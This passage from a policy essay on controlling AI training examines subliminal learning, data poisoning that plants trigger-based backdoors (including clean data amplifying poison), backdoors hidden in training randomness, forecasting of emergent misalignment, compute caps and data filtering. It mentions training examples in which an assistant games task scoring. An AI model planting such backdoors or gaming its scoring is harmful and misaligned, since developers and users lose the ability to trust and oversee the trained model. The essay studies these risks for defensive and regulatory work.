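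Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, dispute how general subliminal learning is. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with an intermediate number of additional weights and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. The effect also depended on context. A student that had trained with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) identifying it as ChatGPT named the wolf in up to 97.9% of its answers about animals. With a prompt identifying it as Qwen, the figure was about 1%.

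Later evidence only partly supports this objection. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports subliminal transfer in all nine runs that fine-tuned a whole model, but in six of them the trait later vanished. Subliminal learning appears fragile, and an honest developer may rarely produce a strong case by accident. But an attacker can try many settings and keep the one that works.

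An operator has some defences. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that identified and prevented the transfer of animal preferences without harming performance on the training task. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where data comes from and testing the model that wrote it. The best evidence of transfer is for teachers and students with the same base model, so an operator who records the source of every dataset could refuse to train a model on text from another model with the same base, a check that a reviewer who sees only the text cannot make.

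### Clean data that brings out a backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* provides the most direct evidence against reviewing datasets one at a time. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. People usually create one by adding "poisoned" examples to the training data. Clarke and colleagues found cases in which clean examples made the poison work, although developers would expect them to dilute it.

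Researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, then gave it requests from a user named Michael to continue a list of numbers. They kept 5,000 of its lists, none of which contained a word of German. Without the instruction, the same model wrote 100,000 more lists for users with other names or no name. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model and asked each one ten everyday questions, with and without the name Michael.

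| Training data | Replies in German when the prompt mentions Michael | Replies in German otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean lists | 72% | 0% |

The extra training steps that came with the larger dataset do not explain the difference. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as were used for the mixture produced no German replies, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced them at most 4% of the time. Removing the names from every example brought the rate of German replies back to zero. With the total held at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were. A second set of runs peaked lower and at a slightly different share of poisoned lists, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

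The effect does not depend on subliminal learning. In another test, the poisoned examples were 600 requests from Michael for the name of a bird, answered with obsolete names from an 1838 book. The model trained on these examples seldom sounded like someone from the 19th century. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current names, the trained model sounded like someone from the 19th century in 71.9% of its replies to Michael.

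A further experiment used examples in which an assistant games the scoring of small tasks. Each example included a system prompt asking the assistant to do this, which developers do to stop the habit from spreading. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, not much more than the untrained model's 4.3%. When the examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest was clean, the rate under that prompt rose to 15.7%, but it stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary prompt.

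Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Every poisoned example has two notable features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). Let *k* be the part of the German habit that the student attributes to the task and *g* the part that it attributes to the name. The poisoned lists require only that *k* + *g* be close to 1, where 1 is the teacher's full habit. Training also favours small changes to the model, which acts like a penalty of

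*a* *k*² + *c* *g*².

The paper assumes that the model represents the task much more strongly than a single name, so *a* is much smaller than *c*. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the easiest way to make *k* and *g* add up to 1 is *g* = *a*/(*a* + *c*), or about 0.03. The student therefore links nearly all of what it learns to the task. An everyday question contains no list of numbers, so only *g*, which is small, affects the answer, and the student replies in English.

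A clean list shows the task without the German habit, which forces *k* toward zero. The name then has to account for the poisoned lists, and *g* rises. With *P* poisoned and *N* clean examples, the share of the habit that the student attributes to the name is

*g* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*)),

where *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. For 5,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the formula gives 0.03. With 100,000 clean lists of the same kind it gives 0.76. The closeness to 72% is a coincidence, because *g* is not a percentage of replies and the constants are only examples. With unrelated data, *q* is 0 and *g* stays at 0.03.

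The formula matches several other results, including measurements inside the models. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions reduced German replies to zero. With 100,000 clean lists, the model needed a minimum of between 400 and 500 poisoned lists to learn the backdoor. Training a student only on poisoned lists shifted its internal activity slightly toward German for every name. Training one on the mixture shifted it about six times as far for Michael and hardly at all for other names. But the regression cannot explain why a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor without any clean data once it had 50,000 or more poisoned lists.

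An approval process that checks each dataset separately can miss a backdoor. Suppose a user can combine approved datasets, and one of them is the 5,000 poisoned lists. A reader would see only numbers. An operator could also train a model on the dataset and test it, but that model would never answer in German. The 100,000 clean lists would also pass, because they are harmless. Each approval would be correct for that dataset alone, yet a model trained on both has a backdoor. There are too many possible mixtures to check in advance, so an operator would have to review the combination in each specification. A test of the resulting model would find this backdoor only if some question mentioned Michael.

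The models were small, and the researchers built the poison themselves. They have not tested pre-training or the full fine-tuning of larger models. The clean data usually had to resemble the poison closely, which makes an accidental match less likely. But such a match could occur when a developer trains one model to imitate several specialist models, as DeepSeek does. Clarke and colleagues point out that one specialist with a bad trait could supply the poison, its subject could act as the trigger, and the other specialists would supply the clean data.

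### How few documents are enough

Large datasets are also hard to review because a small number of documents can change what a model learns. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents meant to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The models did not learn this backdoor from 100 such documents, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

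For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, that is about one document in a million. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250. Specification B has almost 60 times as much text, so the chance would be smaller if the pattern continued at that size.

An automatic filter can check every document and would easily catch this poison, since gibberish looks nothing like ordinary text. Anthropic, which took part in the study, notes that the backdoors were simple and the behaviours low-stakes. More dangerous behaviours might need more examples. The researchers did get a similar result in fine-tuning, where poisoned examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Again, the number of examples mattered much more than their share of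 the data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

In these experiments, clean data made little difference to the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor. Training on clean data afterwards weakened an existing backdoor, but clean data strengthened one in the experiments with number lists. So a reviewer who knows only the proportion of suspicious examples has little basis for predicting what the model will learn.

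### Hidden behaviour in the random numbers

Training also depends on random numbers, which set the initial weights and the order of the examples. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who controls these numbers can plant a backdoor without altering the data or the training code. In one example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly keep a key that shows how to change a few digits of any application so that the model approves it, and sell this service to applicants.

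The proof covers simple models whose first layer consists of random weights that training never changes. The dishonest company runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but hides a pattern in the random weights. Anyone with the key can use the pattern to reverse the model's decision on any input. Even with all the weights and training data, the bank cannot find the pattern in any reasonable time unless someone can efficiently solve certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar construction covers networks with one hidden layer of random units. Whether the approach extends to other popular training methods is an open question.

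A declarative training interface can largely close this route, because a user who sets only a seed has much less freedom than someone who chooses every random weight. The result therefore applies most directly to whoever runs the random number generator. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the party checking the training should supply the randomness, or that several servers should generate it jointly in a way that requires only one of them to be honest.

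A user who can influence only the labels of the training examples is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can always work out the rule behind such a backdoor. The attacker's training run learned the rule from labelled examples, so the defender can run the same procedure and learn it too. But the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and the proof does not provide them. It also does not cover backdoors that enter through the random numbers.

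### Forecasting misalignment before training

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass automated safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

But a reviewer can be useful without being infallible, and some of these effects are partly predictable. Li and colleagues measured how close the base model's internal activity on each test prompt was to its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, models misbehaved more on the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues also predicted alignment scores from activity recorded before fine-tuning. An interface's operator has the weights of its base models, so it could make such measurements for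 every request. However, the measurements show where misbehaviour is likely to appear, and the researchers already knew that their datasets caused it.

An approval process has to determine whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), significantly more common. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 5,000 such questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure, and fine-tuned the models to get the answers.

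The main measure of forecast quality is AUROC, the probability that the forecaster gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The leading AI models tested scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly, so an operator who asked one of them whether a dataset was safe would learn very little. Models forecasting their own behaviour did slightly worse than chance.

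A more structured forecaster reached 0.80. An AI auditor searches the dataset and writes a report on its harmful patterns. A second step uses the report to score how consistently the data pushes toward the failure in question and how strongly it pushes toward misbehaviour of any kind. A logistic regression combines these two scores with the failure's frequency in earlier training runs and the base model's existing tendency toward it. The researchers fitted the regression on results from weaker models and tested it on five stronger models and on new datasets, which is close to what an operator would need.

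An AUROC of 0.80 means that the forecaster ranks one pair in five the wrong way round. An approval process also needs a cutoff. On a test set with equal numbers of failures and non-failures, the structured forecaster classified 69.7% correctly. Suppose that it is right about 70% of the time on both, and that failures emerge in 22% of cases, as in the benchmark. The results for 1,000 cases would then be:

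| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Failure would emerge | 66 | 154 |
| No failure would emerge | 546 | 234 |

About 11% of the approved requests would still go wrong, half the rate without screening, and the operator would reject 234 harmless requests. A stricter cutoff would let fewer failures through but reject more harmless requests. Screening would be useful for deciding which requests to test more closely, but it falls far short of guaranteeing that approved requests won't go wrong.

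Another weakness is that these numbers come from a multiple-choice test. Chen and colleagues measured each failure with 200 four-option questions, each with one misaligned option. A model that picks the right option may still behave badly in a long conversation or while working as an agent. When the researchers used their forecasts to remove risky examples from a real collection of conversations, the trained models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the improvement in an audit of open-ended behaviour was too small to distinguish from chance.

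All the datasets had about 1,000 examples, and the forecaster has not been tested on pre-training or reinforcement learning. It also relies on an auditor that reads the content, so number lists like those written for Michael would probably give it no useful information. The benchmark covers only alignment failures, so even a perfect score would not show how capable the trained model will be.

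## Limits on scale

Capability tends to grow with scale, and an operator can limit scale without judging the content of any dataset. A scale limit caps the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, or training compute, which depends on both. The specification already contains these numbers, so the interface can check them before training starts.

### Calculating training compute

For a standard transformer with *N* parameters that trains on *D* tokens, the training compute in FLOP is about

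*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

The model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which matter mainly when passages are long.

Specification A, with 85 million parameters and 3 billion tokens, takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. Specification B, with 64 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, takes about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four million times as much.

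A cap on parameters alone is easy to get around. A user limited to 8 billion parameters could use as much compute as specification B by training on 120 trillion tokens, or by repeating a smaller dataset. A user could get around a cap on tokens alone by choosing a larger model, but a compute cap prevents both workarounds.

For a mixture of experts, *N* is the number of parameters active for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its first stage took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would make this estimate 33 times too high.

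### What scale predicts

Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known scaling laws in 2020. Their plots, which the programming podcast CoRecursive reproduces, show test loss falling as a power law in compute, data and parameters. A later form combines the last two:

*L* = *E* + *a*/*N*ᵅ + *b*/*D*ᵝ.

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate the other constants from many training runs. If α is 0.3, which is close to published estimates, halving the second term takes about ten times as many parameters. The returns diminish smoothly enough that developers can fit the curve to small runs and forecast the loss of a large one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still recommends using loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

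Particular abilities are harder to forecast. Some seem to appear suddenly as models grow, as three-digit addition did in GPT-3. Sceptics reply that the scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump. For example, if a five-token answer earns credit only when every token is right, a model whose accuracy on each token rises from 50% to 80% to 95% will see its share of correct answers rise from 3% to 33% to 77%. Sceptics also point to small models that have some of the supposedly sudden abilities.

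*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by loss instead of size. Models with the same data source, architecture and loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain point, even with scoring that gave partial credit. So scoring probably explains some of the sudden jumps in performance, but not all of them.

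An operator choosing a cap can detect a gradual improvement early only if somebody is already measuring the right skill, and smaller models may show no sign of a real threshold. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

### Thresholds in law

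Several laws already use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January | The developer must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents; the largest developers must also publish a safety framework |
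| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Similar duties, plus registration for the largest developers |
| Draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 10²⁴ | Proposal | A ban on the training run |

None of the three laws in the table caps training compute. New York's governor signed the final text of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Developers of any size have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as "large" (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026). The closest thing to a permit is a rule that forbids large developers to develop or deploy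 a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). But a developer meets that condition by filing the statement and paying a fee, however capable the model is.

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and notes that an Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and calls this the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

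A stricter bill pending in New York, the RAISE Act 2.0, would let a state office limit the computing resources that developers use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. Two legislators introduced it in late October 2026. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years.

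Specification B falls below 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would not trigger the EU's presumption or the higher American thresholds. Only the draft treaty would stop it. The largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a much stronger model, but its first stage of training used about a quarter as much compute, just under the threshold. Its later training may have pushed the total over, but the comparison shows how quickly the capability attainable with a fixed number of FLOP can increase.

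### Better algorithms

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* defines algorithmic progress as improvements in architectures, optimizers and other methods that reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Three estimates that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares put the halving time for that compute at between 6 and 8 months. If it halves every *h* months, then after *t* months a cap of *C* allows what

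*C* × 2^(*t*/*h*)

would have bought when the cap was set.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates much faster rates. It tracks how the least training compute used to reach each capability level falls over time. This method relies on subjective weights for the levels, and it probably captures gains from distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) as well as from new algorithms. But a regulator may care most about this rate, because it describes how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a known capability declines.

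| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Time until a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP fits under 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8-fold | 27 months |
| Halving every 6 months | 4-fold | 20 months |
| MIRI, low | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, high | 60-fold | 7 months |

A very low cap may remain more effective than these figures suggest, because many innovations that greatly improve large training runs help little in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers: a mixture of experts might save about 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

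Progress can also come in bursts. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, with 13 models measured on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

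These figures do not isolate the effect of algorithms, because OpenAI's newer models may also have used more compute. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz similarly notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. Techkoll reports that two broad capability indexes show no matching break in trend.

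The sevenfold figure is therefore weak evidence that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. But even gw's explanation counts against a fixed cap, because it means years of improvements can reach a product within months, possibly between two scheduled reviews of the cap. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki also thinks another burst of better training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

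### Limiting loss instead of compute

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity (the exponential of the loss) and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Such a limit still applies when pre-training algorithms improve, because a model that reaches the same loss with less compute also reaches the same limit. An interface cannot determine the final loss from a specification, but it could measure the loss during training and stop the run when the loss reaches the limit.

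The weakness of limiting pre-training loss is that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing the loss of its base model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

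In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this gap from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equally good base models and by 13.3 points a year among the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, so a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result applies to closed models, especially if a cap left later training as the only way to improve.

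Developers could also game the perplexity measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might not know how to judge an unusual tokenizer or a different training objective. A declarative training interface has an advantage here because its maintainers choose the tokenizers and objectives.

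### Capability that comes from outside the training run

Distillation lets a small model learn from a stronger one. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* describes Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that matched GPT-4o on some difficult benchmarks after training on synthetic data that GPT-4o had written. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples from its R1 model to train several smaller ones. A comment under Hoogland's post estimates that these examples contain 1 to 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of a typical pre-training dataset. Fine-tuning a 64-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens would take about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute in specification B.

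New York's legislators had considered this problem. The earlier text of the RAISE Act, which JD Supra summarizes, also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. The amendment in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed that text and based the new definition on training compute. The old clause might not have covered many models. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2.50 an hour, the fine-tuning job above costs about $7,000, well below that clause's threshold.

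A training cap also does not cover the compute used to run the model. Generating one token takes about 2 × *N* FLOP, so a model from specification B could write a million tokens of reasoning using about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A thousand attempts of that length would use about 1/45,000 of the training compute.

METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they turn extra output into better results. If so, Techkoll explains, benchmark scores can keep rising while the loss hardly changes, which may be why the capability indexes show no break in 2026. Epoch AI could not separate the effects of longer reasoning, more inference compute and more reinforcement learning, because developers introduced all three within a few months. But progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

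With self-play, a model can produce its own training data. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random weights and the rules of chess. It played against itself, searching ahead from each position. Training then adjusted the network to prefer the moves the search had favoured and to predict who would win. A better network made the search stronger, and the stronger search produced better examples. Within hours AlphaZero was beating Stockfish, which was built on decades of human chess knowledge.

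AlphaZero generated its training data through self-play, so a form describing its training would list no dataset, and a cap on training tokens would not apply. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to play the games and fewer than 100 to train the network, so the operator also has to count the compute used to generate data. Self-play works best where a program can check the outcome, as in games or formal proofs, so it is much less useful for getting around a cap in areas such as persuasive writing.

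### Counting a model's ancestry

Suppose a user uses a single field to name the model from specification B as a base model, and asks for fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens. The job takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/15,000 of the compute used to train B. An interface that caps each job at 10²¹ FLOP would approve it, but the resulting model's total training compute, including B's, would be nearly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A user could also split a large run into smaller jobs. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per job, six jobs that each continue from the last would be enough to train B from scratch.

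The cap therefore has to apply to

*C*(total) = *C*(this job) + ∑ *C*ᵢ,

where the sum covers every earlier job that contributed to the model and counts each one once. If a user merges ten specialists with the same base model, the base model counts once and each specialist's own training is added. California's law already counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original training run. The preamble to the EU's AI Act goes further and includes the compute for generating synthetic data.

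Some contributions to a model's compute total are hard to count. Solar Open 2 inherited a small part of its starting parameters from its predecessor, and nobody knows how much of the predecessor's ability came with them. The cautious choice is to count all of the predecessor's compute. Teacher models are a bigger problem because web pages now contain a lot of AI-written text, so a strict rule would trace almost every new model back to every popular chatbot. A workable rule could count a teacher only when someone generated its text for training, although this would miss some distillation. For a base model from another company, the operator would also need a compute figure that it can verify.

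### Setting a cap low and revising it

Supporters of scale limits can accept nearly all of this and still argue for a low cap. An operator can set the cap well below the scale of any model known to be dangerous, test the largest models it allows, and revise it if the tests or new research justify a change. The operator does not have to predict which ability will appear at which scale. Even if some capable models fall under the cap, it still makes most of them harder to train.

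The main objection to a scale cap is that size is a poor guide to danger. A chess model with the size and training compute of specification B would fail the same test as B, although it would only play chess. Large protein or weather models could fail too, and a protein model's dangers depend on what it can design, not on its FLOP count. A small distilled model could pass. An operator could allow more compute for narrow datasets, but would then have to judge the data, which the cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

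Revising the cap is also difficult, because it has to keep falling just to hold the permitted capability constant. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP has to fall to about 3.7 × 10²³ after three years, not much more than GPT-3 used in 2020. Each reduction would outlaw projects that had been legal the year before. Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while a limit prevented their use. If someone stole those algorithms, or if the limit ended, progress could catch up very quickly. They still support a limit, because almost every way of slowing AI builds up some unused progress, and the benefit of the delay could outweigh the harm from the later acceleration.

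A declarative training interface can avoid part of this problem because its users cannot add new algorithms. Better algorithms weaken its compute cap only when the maintainers add them. Before releasing each new component, the maintainers can train a model with it at the cap, measure the model's capability, and lower the cap if necessary. A compute cap can therefore remain effective considerably longer in an interface than in a law that applies to every developer.

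An interface that capped the total training compute of a model and all its ancestors at 10²² FLOP would exclude any model trained with as much compute as GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If it also excluded text from stronger models, it would come fairly close to bounding capability, though only for the algorithms and datasets on its lists. But it would be of little use to a laboratory developing competitive language models. With a cap high enough for that work, the permitted models may already be dangerous, and training them on an approved dataset written by a stronger model can make them more capable without adding parameters.

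## Limits on training data

A data limit restricts what the training text may be about or where it may come from. An operator can filter dangerous topics out of a broad corpus, or admit only text from an approved narrow domain, such as chess games or protein sequences. A dangerous document that nobody notices stays in the filtered corpus, but the narrow one excludes it because nobody approved it. Most research is about filtering, because a model trained on a filtered corpus can still serve general purposes.

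### Removing topics from a broad corpus

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a technical blocklist, or 8.4% of the main corpus. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged.

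The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless knowledge. The original test was easy to game, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. On a harder version, in which the models never saw the options side by side, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

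The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back either. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 305 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms, but they think good data may be harder to obtain than computing power, because the datasets and tests they relied on cost over $200,000 to make.

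Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found a smaller effect at Anthropic. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on questions about harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

of what the model knew beyond guessing. General knowledge, code and prose did not suffer significantly. The unfiltered model knew little about the subject to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a much stronger one.

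Chen and colleagues also found that a filter's test score can fail to predict its effect on the trained model. They compared six classifiers on synthetic documents, and the best one was highly accurate on both harmful and harmless text. But when they added it as a second step to their filter, the trained model's score on harmful knowledge rose slightly. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents. An operator should therefore judge a filter by testing models trained on the filtered data.

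A filter's errors matter more in a large corpus. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. Suppose 0.1% of the 15 trillion tokens in specification B concern a dangerous subject. A filter that catches 98% of those tokens would miss 300 million, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore the filtered knowledge. The model would therefore see a lot of text on the subject, though it would probably learn less from text scattered through a huge corpus than from the same text in a concentrated course of fine-tuning.

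Filtering can be more precise if it works on tokens instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker. In another, they left the medical tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them.

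The largest model trained with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The models trained with blanked-out tokens scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than normal on biology, but kept their other knowledge. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Restoring the lost knowledge after blanking took 13 times as many tokens as after a leading method of "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a trained model.

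Rathi and Radford found that blanking tokens in the training data made models easier to control, even though an ignorant model might be less able to recognize dangerous questions. After training to refuse medical questions, the models trained with blanked tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

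Filtering training data seems more promising as a limit on a model's capabilities than on its dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues point to other experiments in which removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to manipulate. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests does not depend on any particular facts.

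### Storing a topic in removable parameters

Every harmful document that a filter misses trains the whole model. Shilov and colleagues, working at Anthropic and elsewhere, tried to contain such errors by reserving a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. Training then works as follows:

1. Text labelled as belonging to the subject changes only the reserved parameters.
2. For text confidently labelled as something else, the training program switches the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
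3. Unlabelled text trains the whole model in the usual way.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The method still works when some labels are missing because the reserved parameters soon specialize in the unwanted subject. Unlabelled text on that subject then mostly changes those parameters too. In a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After the reserved parameters were deleted, the model was only as good at Spanish as if it had been trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

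In a more realistic test, the researchers removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They then measured how much biology text it took to bring the model's predictions back to normal.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment as well | 92 million |
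| Deleting reserved parameters | 92 million |

Deletion was thus about as durable as the strict filter, and the model kept more of what it had learned from the neighbouring subjects. Deletion required about 5% to 6% more compute. The models were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so the evidence concerns only how well they predicted text.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp a removable module each, so one training run yields 16 combinations. When all the labels were present, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. When half were missing, the model without its modules predicted the unwanted text as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through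 training. Filtering removed much less, leaving a model that did as well as an ordinary one 85% of the way through.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that none of the company's production models use the method, and that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. An interface that used the method would also have to delete the modules before returning the weights, because the trained model still has the knowledge until they are deleted.

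### Genome and protein models without viral data

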